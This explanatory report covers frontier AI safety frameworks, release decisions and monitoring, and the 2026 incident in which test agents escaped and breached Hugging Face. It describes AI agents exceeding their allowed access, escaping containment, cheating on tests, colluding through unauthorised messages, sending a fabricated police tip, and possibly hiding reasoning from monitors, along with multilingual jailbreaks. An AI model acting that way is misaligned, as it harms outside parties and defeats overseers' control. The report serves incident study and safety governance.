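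The two companies' commitments differ at the higher thresholds. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. If a model reaches Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic promises to extend its existing protections to more uses, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and advise policymakers on them. It recommends that the industry as a whole protect such models well enough that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to steal them or reliably break their safeguards, but it won't commit to doing this alone.

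Anthropic used to promise to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now argues that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the revised policy, lists the ASL-3 protections among the commitments Anthropic still makes regardless of what competitors do.

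The argument about pausing is plausible, but any company could use it to excuse almost any release. OpenAI's promise is stronger as written, but OpenAI decides when its safeguards are good enough to end the halt. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its Astra model had reached Critical for hacking, and it paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Less than a month later, it had concluded that the model did meet the threshold and was describing the safeguards for its release.

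### Decide whether to release it

Once the safeguards are in place, the developer estimates how much risk remains and decides whether to accept it. The Frontier Model Forum recommends separating the people who assess a model from those who build it, and making clear who is responsible for the decision.

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the group can recommend approval, more testing or stronger safeguards. The company's leaders then accept or reject the group's advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

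At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the decision and then inform the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board and the trust must explicitly approve the decision if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies are already creating. This requirement is a useful check because pointing to other companies is the easiest excuse for going ahead. But in ordinary cases at either company, executives who also have a product to sell make the final decision.

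Companies rarely define a risk tolerance, so their frameworks describe acceptable risk only in general terms. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" risk. Anthropic promises to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The British guide suggested keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable", a phrase companies in other industries also use.

Competition can also affect the decision. For models that could fully or dramatically automate AI research, Anthropic promises to delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, or if its competitors all have strong safety measures and it needs time to match them. If at least one close competitor is less careful, which is more likely, Anthropic may still delay but doesn't promise to.

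### Monitor it afterwards

A decision to release a model can go out of date. OpenAI records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what could invalidate that reasoning. It looks for incidents through automated monitoring, reports from staff and users, and press coverage, then investigates the cause and checks whether it must tell a regulator. The UK government suggested reassessing a model's risks whenever it gained access to new tools, which is good advice now that models routinely use tools.

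Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all of its publicly available models and some it uses only internally. If its safeguards have changed since the last report, it must explain how the changes affect overall risk. Anthropic says its earlier plans for dealing with jailbreaks (tricks that get past a model's safeguards) included quickly retraining its classifiers and testing them against the new jailbreak.

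Monitoring can be expensive. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A company under pressure to cut costs might be tempted to monitor less, especially if its competitors already monitor less.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so its developer can't reliably monitor its use or withdraw it. Bengio and colleagues estimated in 2025 that these models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. The practices for this final step therefore don't cover a large and capable part of the field.

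### One invented model, two careful companies

Two invented companies, Alder and Birch, have each trained a new model and got the same test results. The scores and thresholds in this example are also invented.

Both have identified biological weapons as a severe risk. Their threshold is meaningful help for novices in making a known pathogen, and both decided in advance that "meaningful" meant raising novices' success rate in a safe simulation by at least 15 percentage points. These are the results:

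| Test | Invented result | What would suggest low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Biology benchmark | 78%, against 61% for the previous model | A score no higher than the previous model's |
| Fixing laboratory mistakes | 52%, against an average of 50% for specialists | A score below the specialists' average |
| Simulation with 60 novices | 10 of 30 succeed with the model and 6 of 30 without it | A difference of less than 15 points |

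Neither the first two tests nor the simulation rules out the danger. Success in the simulation rose 13 points, from 20% to 33%, but so few people took part that the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 9 points to a rise of about 35, so the model might be useless to a novice or extremely helpful.

Alder decides that its model hasn't reached the threshold. The simulation was the most realistic test, and the result was below the level Alder had set beforehand. Its specialists also think that most novices would still fail to obtain the materials. Alder releases the model on time with its usual safeguards and pays for a larger simulation. The new simulation needs roughly 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point rise.

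Birch decides that it can't rule out the danger, so it acts as if the model has reached the threshold. It adds a classifier, limits detailed help with virology to researchers it has vetted, and tightens security around the weights. Its red team spends 200 hours attacking the safeguarded model and finds one jailbreak that gets past both the refusal training and the classifier. Birch fixes the problem, and the red team finds nothing in another 200 hours of attacks. Birch releases the model six weeks late.

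Both companies followed their own rules, but they first had to judge whether an unclear result counts as reaching the threshold. Birch then had to judge whether 200 hours without a successful attack was enough. Nobody knows whether it is, and a third company might have wanted 1,000 hours.

Birch has the better case. If it was wrong, it lost six weeks and annoyed some biologists, whereas a mistake by Alder could contribute to an epidemic. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind made the same choice as Birch in 2025. Still, Alder has a reason to be reluctant. As models improve, the usual tests will rule out less and less, and a company that treats every unclear result as a crossed threshold will eventually be responding to weak tests rather than to what its models can do.

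The wording of a framework could also change the answer. Alder might argue under Anthropic's framework that the simulation covered only making a pathogen, not deploying it. Under OpenAI's framework, the novices working without the model should have only the tools of 2021. If they used a current chatbot, the new model would probably seem less helpful than it was.

Four months later, Alder's larger simulation shows a rise of 17 points. Alder has to add Birch's safeguards to a model that people already use every day. It can do this because the model runs on Alder's own servers. If Alder had published the weights, the result would have come too late for it to add the safeguards.

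### Changes since the UK's nine processes

The nine processes that the UK government listed in October 2023 are a useful record of what people thought mattered before most companies had a framework. Some are now central to frontier safety, while others have received much less attention:

| Process in 2023 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Responsible capability scaling | The basis of today's safety frameworks |
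| Model evaluations and red-teaming | Routine, with more demanding kinds of test |
| Model reporting and information sharing | Common, through system cards and risk reports |
| Security controls, including for model weights | In eleven of the twelve frameworks |
| Reporting structure for vulnerabilities | Survives partly as rewards for people who find jailbreaks |
| Identifiers of AI-generated material | Not among METR's nine elements |
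| Research on AI risks | Not among the nine elements, though companies still set research goals |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Central, with deployment safeguards in all twelve frameworks |
| Data input controls and audits | Mostly one optional safeguard, the filtering of training data |

Watermarks and other labels for AI-generated material have probably become less prominent because they do little to prevent a catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues found that the tools had improved, but that companies used them inconsistently and people could remove or forge the marks fairly easily.

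The loss of attention to training data is harder to defend. The British guide suggested that both developers and outsiders should audit the data for material that could make a model dangerous. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that filtering the data may protect open-weight models better than trying to make them unlearn a subject later. Since developers can't monitor those models after release, filtering is one of the few safeguards likely to last.

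British officials also wanted companies to tell the government when a model reached a threshold, and again before deploying it. They suggested that companies share risk assessments with other AI companies. Neither practice has its own entry among METR's nine elements, although companies have since made separate promises to governments about testing.

The frameworks also focus on a narrower set of harms than the 2023 summit, which addressed societal harms as well as misuse and loss of control. Most frameworks now leave out problems such as discrimination. Anthropic says it handles other risks through its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. That division is reasonable as long as readers don't assume a safety framework covers every risk.

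The main addition since 2023 is protection against the model itself. Officials named loss of control as a risk that year, but none of their nine processes dealt specifically with a model that deceives its testers or sabotages its developer's work. Anthropic now has a threshold for such behavior. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes separate protections for research, internal use and public release.

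The 2023 guide recommended only that companies prepare to pause if their safeguards weren't ready. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models while it worked on safety and security. According to People Matters, it acknowledged that the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage.

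## How does an incident become a shared practice?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Over the next four months, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute and three US agencies published four documents on how to develop frontier models more safely.

### The Hugging Face incident

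OpenAI (2026) disclosed the break-in on 21 July and called it an "unprecedented cyber incident". The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to measure the most they could do. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the intrusion.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were trying to cheat on a test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, and some of the tasks may have no known solution. Agents that got stuck began exchanging messages without permission, reached the internet and looked for answers in other organisations' systems. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the agents took some private data from Hugging Face, including source code.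 OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its own customers' data.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this, but Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that it missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. In late May, an internal team noticed that agents had reached the internet without permission. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident, but the leaders who handled it didn't realise how much the agents had been communicating. Staff repaired the faults they knew about and resumed the tests.

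Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, stopped it and announced it on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm and four days before OpenAI connected the two events. If Hugging Face had been less watchful or less open, the public would probably have heard about the incident later.

OpenAI published a full technical report on 26 August. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, published their own investigation of the models' behaviour, so outsiders didn't have to rely only on OpenAI's account.

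### The guidance that existed beforehand

The industry already had some relevant guidance. The Frontier Model Forum published a brief on incident reporting and response on 12 May, coincidentally the date of the first unauthorised message in OpenAI's timeline of the incident. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides for a workshop on 14 May, distinguishes the continual exchange of safety knowledge from formal reports to a government body.

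The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) came out on 3 June, about a week after OpenAI's agents first reached the internet. The Forum called it a preliminary overview and based it on discussions with security experts inside and outside its membership. The Forum asks developers, businesses that deploy agents, and users to choose deliberately how much authority an agent has, including which tools it may use and how agents delegate work to each other. It acknowledges that tighter security can make agents less convenient.

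This was sensible advice, and communication between agents turned out to matter a great deal in July. But sharing responsibility between developers, deployers and users makes most sense for a product that people outside the company already use, and in the ExploitGym tests OpenAI filled all three roles.

### Why internal use got less attention

Safety frameworks were built around model releases, largely because developers worried about misuse by malicious customers. A model that only employees could use seemed to need less protection because customers had no access to it.

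OpenAI had another reason to remove safeguards for hacking tests, because testers learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refuses to attack anything. OpenAI relied on the isolated environment to prevent harm. It already used monitors to read models' reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but it didn't run them on these tests.

After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, protections that were missing during the incident.

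Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who compares the incident to a plane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't passengers. Internal models also do a growing share of the companies' work. Anthropic reported in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of its internal code. A model that introduced small errors into safety research could do serious damage, and nobody outside the company would be able to notice.

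The day before it disclosed the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI described another internal failure. According to Transformer, an unreleased model ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, got onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company's pre-release tests had missed failures like those it saw during internal use. OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring that follows a task from start to finish. It then restored limited access.

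OpenAI had therefore adopted a new practice in response to the incident before other companies could learn from it. Transformer found that the public disclosure came at least ten weeks after the GitHub posting.

### OpenAI's proposals for training

OpenAI first changed its own training. In August, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. On 20 September, another model in training reached the internet. This led OpenAI to pause again that month, for 11 days according to IT Home, a Chinese technology news site.

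Nine days after that second escape, OpenAI published a set of proposed practices for companies that train frontier models. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the practices cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. OpenAI divides them into alignment training, containment and monitoring.

The alignment practices are meant to avoid rewarding a model for cheating. OpenAI recommends that developers check training tasks for flaws, by hand and with AI agents, and penalise models that exploit a test instead of solving the problem. It recommends this because its investigation found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the July intrusion, and that the training had then reinforced it.

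For containment, OpenAI recommends that developers have strong models attack the test environment under controlled conditions, then fix any weaknesses the models find. It also recommends keeping tamper-proof records of what agents do. For monitoring, it recommends a live system that alerts a person on call and automatically pauses the affected training run.

One less obvious proposal is to prevent the software that grades a model during training from seeing the model's step-by-step reasoning. A model penalized for suspicious-looking reasoning might learn to hide it and continue the behaviour, leaving monitors with less evidence.

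OpenAI calls these "best practices" but expects them to change, and it asked others for feedback. For now, it treats safety cases as an "aspirational north star". So in September the practices were still one company's proposals, although OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify them.

### The British and American guidance

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* on 12 October, setting out its view of the emerging challenges facing frontier AI organisations.

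The institute also had an incident of its own. On 23 October it published an investigation into why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (an attack through software or services that other people rely on). An organisation that tests dangerous models can evidently lose control of one too, so guidance for developers alone would be too narrow.

The American document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, came out on 16 October and covers evaluators as well as developers. NIST's CAISSI wrote it with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies were thinking particularly of unreleased, cutting-edge agents with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's July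 tests fit that description almost exactly.

The Hugging Face incident was only part of the reason for this document, which the agencies started before most people knew how much it would be needed. ExecutiveGov traces it to the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan, which called on NIST to add AI to existing guidance on incident response. The work also drew on NIST's May 2026 workshop, which had more than 400 participants, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

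#### Control incidents and near misses

The document's two definitions, which the National Law Review sets out, may be its most lasting part. A control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise an operator's policies, controls or security measures meant to define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. A near miss is an event that didn't become a control incident but presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

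If an agent gets past one barrier around its test environment but a second barrier stops it, that is probably a near miss. If it gets past both and reaches the internet, that is probably a control incident, even if it does no damage. By that reading, OpenAI had a control incident in late May, about six weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face. A company could disagree, depending on how it interprets the word "significant".

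In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the trouble, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system or its data is the target. The definition also covers events that don't involve hacking, such as an agent making a payment or moving a machine without authorisation.

"Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action, so the agencies don't count it as a control incident when an agent follows instructions that an attacker hid in a web page. This helps investigators distinguish a model that departed from its task on its own from one that someone hijacked.

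In the July incident, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then did so after another agent told it to. This case is harder to classify, but it presumably counts as uninstructed because no person gave the order and the definition covers groups of agents.

#### The five stages

The agencies group their ten practices into five stages:

| Stage | Practices | What an organisation should do |
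|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 2 | Give agents only the access they need, rehearse for failures, and start only when senior leaders are satisfied with the risk |
| Detect | 2 | Define what each agent may do, watch for departures from it, and test the monitors |
| Respond | 2 | Preserve the evidence, shut down the agents involved and pause similar ones |
| Recover | 1 | Verify containment before restarting, and record what risk remains |
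| Report | 3 | Notify affected parties and the government, and inform the public where appropriate |

The recovery stage addresses a mistake OpenAI made in early July, when it resumed testing after fixing only part of the problem. The new guidance says that before resuming, an organisation should check that its stronger controls would have caught the original incident, for example by replaying the agents' recorded activity. If the incident happened during training, it should also avoid a fix that teaches the model to hide the behaviour.

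At the reporting stage, the agencies ask organisations to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those who weren't its final target. They also ask organisations to voluntarily share details of control incidents and near misses with CAISSI and the NSA after meeting any legal duties to report.

The document is voluntary. Members of a NIST consortium group on agents commented on it before publication, and NIST plans a standing community to exchange lessons and inform later guidance. It also plans to revise its main guide to incident response. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect the practices to become the benchmark for whether a company designed and deployed its AI reasonably. They also advise companies to consider running their investigations under a lawyer's direction, so that legal privilege can protect the findings. That is normal legal advice, but it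 could prevent other developers from learning the lessons that the agencies want companies to share.

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive at the security company Mitiga, criticises the document for being written for organisations that train or test agents. None of the outside organisations affected by the recent incidents was doing either at the time. The executive wants companies to keep their own records of what agents do in their systems, because a developer may not notify them until months later. A security company has an interest in saying so, but Hugging Face's experience supports the argument, because its own staff and tools caught the July intrusion.

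### Safety reviews before internal use

On 18 November, OpenAI described the safety reviews it now applies before a model reaches the public. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before people outside the company can use it.

The protections change with the stage. During research, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, and trains its frontier models without live internet access. Once employees use a model for practical work, it may need access to internal messages and code, and OpenAI then relies more on the model's training and on controls over what it can do. IT Home adds that OpenAI has built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

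Treating internal use as a kind of release is probably the most important change from the incident, because it closes the gap that let a powerful model run with fewer protections than a public chatbot. OpenAI presents the reviews as its own rules, already in force, whereas it offered its September practices for comment. Other developers can copy the reviews, but nobody has asked them to agree to do so.

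### Would the new monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI tested its new monitoring by replaying recorded activity from July. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. That was more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face and would have left plenty of time to stop them.

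This is encouraging, but OpenAI was testing its own system on an incident it had already studied for weeks. In its August account, OpenAI said it had used hindsight to make a monitor better at recognising the behaviour involved. The result is also hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, because a monitor that raised the alarm constantly would have passed the replay too.

The escape on 20 September is better evidence, because the monitoring had to deal with something new. It flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The containment had still failed, because the model had reached the internet.

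One of the main failures was that people at OpenAI had seen the agents' unauthorised internet access in late May, but the information didn't reach those who needed it. Faster alerts would have done little about that. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who must respond to a warning and who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That rule may matter more than the new software, provided staff follow it when a pause would be expensive.

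### Learning from the failures that companies disclose

This route to new practices is fast. OpenAI published its proposals ten weeks after it disclosed the incident, and the US agencies published theirs about two weeks later. The practices also respond to real events, which are a firmer basis than many of the expert opinions behind earlier guidance.

The guidance is limited to incidents that somebody has noticed and disclosed. Between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised behaviour during training or testing, according to the Mitiga executive. The executive's own tally, from company reports and other documented instances, is over 80. About half the cases reached an outside party.

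Some incidents took months to be detected, reported or confirmed. Anthropic took 72 days to detect that one of its models had sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police. OpenAI notified the Australian government 84 days after an agent breached a Medicare portal, and Google took about four months to confirm that Gemini had breached three companies. A developer with worse monitoring might have found none of these incidents, and would look safer as a result.

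Some kinds of failure are also more likely to be disclosed than others. The victim of a break-in may go public before the developer does, as Hugging Face did. When a model quietly distorts its developer's research, there is no outside victim to report it. Practices for containing agents will therefore probably improve faster than practices for catching subtle sabotage, whichever is more dangerous.

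OpenAI wrote two of the four documents and was responsible for the incident behind them, so it knows the details better than anyone but also has an interest in which failures get the most attention. The US agencies recommend several of the same measures, including tamper-resistant records, automatic shutdowns and having companies attack their own containment. This isn't independent confirmation, because the two sets of recommendations came out within weeks of each other and respond to many of the same events.

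More reports of near misses would help a lot. Near misses should be more common than disasters and less embarrassing to admit, and the US definition gives companies a shared way to count them. Reporting them is still voluntary, and according to one observer quoted in Transformer, even the Hugging Face incident seemingly fell outside state reporting laws. If OpenAI had been routinely writing up such events for outsiders in May, someone would have had to explain why its agents were on the internet, and might have realised what the explanation meant.

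## How do competing companies agree on a shared practice?

A company can adopt a cheap safeguard on its own, but an expensive one is harder to adopt unless competitors do too. Customers may leave for a competitor that skips it, and that competitor's model may still cause the accident the safeguard was meant to prevent.

### Why agreement helps

Suppose Alder and Birch, the two invented companies from the biological example, each earn $100 million a year and are considering a safeguard that costs $20 million a year. If only one adopts it, $10 million of business moves to the other. A serious accident would hurt both companies, whoever caused it, because customers and governments would turn against the whole industry. The expected cost of accidents to each company is $50 million a year if neither has the safeguard, $45 million if only one has it and $10 million if both do. These invented numbers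 give the following profits, in millions of dollars:

| | Birch adopts it | Birch doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder adopts it** | Alder 70, Birch 70 | Alder 25, Birch 65 |
| **Alder doesn't** | Alder 65, Birch 25 | Alder 50, Birch 50 |

Suppose two competing companies, Alder and Birch, are each deciding whether to adopt a safeguard. Alder does best by matching Birch. If Birch adopts the safeguard, Alder earns 70 with it and 65 without it. If Birch doesn't, Alder earns 25 with it and 50 without it. Both companies prefer the outcome in which both adopt, but Alder should adopt only if it is more than 83% sure that Birch will too. It is harder to be that sure with more competitors. If Alder had five rivals and was 95% sure of each, the chance that all five would adopt would be only about 77%, assuming they decide independently.

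In this example a believable promise is enough, because neither company gains by breaking it. But if $20 million of business, instead of $10 million, would move to the company without the safeguard, Alder could earn $75 million by letting Birch adopt it alone. Both companies would then be tempted to cheat, so an agreement would need someone to check on them and a penalty for cheating.

People inside the companies describe a similar problem. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (The Korea Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that commercial incentives could cause a "race to the bottom".

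### Clauses about competitors

Some safety frameworks account for competitors with weaker safeguards. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the danger has changed and to announce the adjustment publicly. It also promises to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

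In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind presents its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warns that its own adoption of them may depend on whether other companies adopt them too. Anthropic separates what it will do alone from what it thinks every developer should do.

These clauses are understandable, since they protect a company from bearing the burden of a safeguard alone. But they also make each company's promise less reassuring to the others. If Alder and Birch both have such a clause, one careless release by a third company could free both from their promises.

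OpenAI's conditions limit the damage, although OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Someone also has to decide which safeguards count as "comparable". That is easier if companies have already agreed on what makes a safeguard good and how to test it, which is much of what the Frontier Model Forum works on.

### How the Frontier Model Forum works

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Three months later, they appointed Chris Meserole as its first executive director and announced a research fund of more than $10 million, according to the Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. The Forum released its first working paper, on red-teaming, at the same time.

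Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report* for 2024–25 lists these six companies as members. The Forum's list of announcements, which runs to July 2026, includes no later changes in membership.

Several important developers don't belong to the Forum, including SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, and all Chinese developers, even though the best open-weight models are Chinese. Six of the twelve companies whose frameworks METR compared in December 2025 aren't members.

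According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, a company can qualify if its model outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A developer several months behind the leaders could meet that test, so the Forum's definition of a frontier model probably isn't what keeps such developers out. To join, they would also need a record of safety work and a wish to contribute.

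The Forum is a 501(c)(6), the American tax category for trade associations and similar bodies, though it says it doesn't lobby. Representatives of its members sit on the operating board, which oversees the executive director. Most of the six board members listed in the annual report work in policy or public affairs. OpenAI's representative, for example, is its head of national security policy. Technical knowledge comes mainly from other staff at the companies and from outside specialists.

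The members aren't entirely independent of one another. Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, and Amazon has a large stake in Anthropic, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, a critical commentary on cooperation between the companies.

Member fees pay for the Forum. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, less than a third of the American government centre's small budget. The separate $12 million research fund includes money from philanthropists. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second. One grant supported a 322-question test on solving practical problems in virology laboratories. Companies, government bodies and academics can all use the test.

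The Forum divides its work into four streams: biology, cyber risks, the security of AI systems, and safety frameworks. In the biology stream, specialists from inside and outside the companies met every two months, and their discussions informed three of the Forum's briefs. Such meetings are a sensible way to find out what companies do and where they agree, but they are less suited to forcing a reluctant company to do more, since the companies supply the Forum's money, its board and much of its expertise.

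### Two years of guidance on safety testing

The Forum's work on safety evaluation shows how a shared practice develops. It began with general advice, moved on to common terms and then detailed methods, and most recently turned to a weakness in companies' existing practices.

The Frontier Model Forum published its early best practices in July 2024. It recommended that testers consult specialists, examine the finished product as well as the underlying model, and phrase each question in several ways, because small changes in wording can greatly change a score. It also suggested measuring marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what someone could already find with a search engine.

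One of the Forum's more useful suggestions was to publish some test questions and hide the rest, so that outsiders can judge the quality of the test without the whole set leaking into the training data of later models. But the advice was loose enough for most companies to agree with. The Forum only recommended these practices, and it didn't specify how many wordings testers should try or how many questions they should publish.

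In December 2024 it added two taxonomies, one of safety evaluations before deployment and one of biological evaluations, sorted by method and subject. The taxonomies are a modest achievement, since they don't commit any company to running the tests, but companies need common terms to compare their results. Comparison is pointless if one company uses "red-teaming" to mean an afternoon of trick questions and another uses it to mean a month of work by virologists.

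The April 2025 technical report gave much more detailed advice on method, covering relative, bottleneck and threat-simulation assessments. But the Frontier Model Forum called it a "field-wide perspective", not a description of any one company's methods, and accepted that any method that rigorously links evidence to conclusions about safety may be equally valid. That flexibility is reasonable while the science is changing quickly, but a member could ignore all three of the report's main methods and still be consistent with it.

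The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (July 2026) reports that safety training rarely happens in languages other than English, and that most benchmarks cover only 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. An attacker might translate a forbidden request into a language the developer hardly tested, or mix two languages in one message to get past the filters.

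The Forum cited a joint exercise in which Singapore's AI Safety Institute and government partners translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. Safeguards against jailbreaks were consistently the weakest, especially outside English. AI graders disagreed substantially with human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. A company that relied on automated grading could therefore think its model was safer than it was.

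The Forum recommends testing models in depth in a few high-priority languages, more lightly in a larger group, and for a minimum level of safety in the rest. It suggests commissioning tests from native speakers who specialize in the relevant danger, instead of just translating English tests. Few people have both kinds of expertise, however, and export controls may restrict who can see the test questions. The Forum also wants developers to test the model and the finished product separately, so they can tell whether the model's training or the surrounding filters failed. It set no deadline and recorded no commitment by any member to do this.

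None of these texts obliges members to do anything. Even when members adopt a shared idea in their own frameworks, they can interpret it differently. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* reported that every member had published a framework naming advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Yet Anthropic's July policy has no threshold for hacking.

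### What competitors may lawfully agree

Antitrust law limits how far this cooperation can go. The main American statute, the Sherman Act, forbids companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts generally condemn an agreement between rivals simply to fix prices or limit output without considering its benefits. They judge most other cooperation by the "rule of reason", weighing its benefits for competition against its harms.

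*AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal analysis on Mondaq, separates the exchanges that officials seem comfortable with from those closer to the line:

| What competitors share or agree | Likely antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks, signs of an attack and ways to defend against it | Low | This is technical information, not commercial plans |
| Joint safety testing | Usually low | Each company can still decide what to do with the results |
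| Technical standards and conditions for deployment | Higher | They can affect product design and exclude smaller rivals |
| Release dates or a slower pace of development | Highest | Customers get fewer or later products |

The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, set a precedent for information sharing between competitors in 2014. They announced that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Their statement covered technical details of attacks, not prices, output, customers or strategic plans. The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 information-sharing agreement covers somewhat similar material.

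If Alder and Birch agree to use the same laboratory simulation, each can still release its model whenever it likes. If Birch's model does well, Birch might release it early, and Alder's customers could switch. But if both companies agree to wait six weeks, neither can release early, and customers can't avoid the delay by switching. An antitrust enforcer may see this as an agreement to reduce output, whatever the companies' motives. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, adds that existing legal protections for joint research would only partly cover such an agreement.

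Good intentions may not be a defence against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the US Supreme Court rejected the argument that engineers could ban competitive bidding because bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. One antitrust expert cited the case in November 2026, in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and warned against asking enforcers to accept less competition in exchange for other kinds of benefits. Another expert pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards and calling them safety measures.

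The hard case is an agreement not to release any model until it passes a common test. In Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, John Bergmayer of the consumer group Public Knowledge says the companies put themselves in a difficult position by talking about slowing down. He thinks they could have stressed shared safety protocols and treated any delay as a consequence. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, is more optimistic, arguing that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run and that the law protects restrictions that are secondary to a legitimate joint project. Courts haven't tested that argument on frontier AI.

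### The antitrust dispute of 2026

Companies had little official guidance when the argument became public. The outgoing Biden administration withdrew the government's guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and the Trump administration began asking for views on a replacement in February 2026, according to AI Central. In April, Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, told a conference that his team discussed AI companies' information-sharing and collaboration "every single day", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) notes that the agencies were still working on the replacement in July.

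On 12 September, Amodei called for developers to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He wanted the government to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" between companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that companies didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption to start work, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), an Associated Press report.

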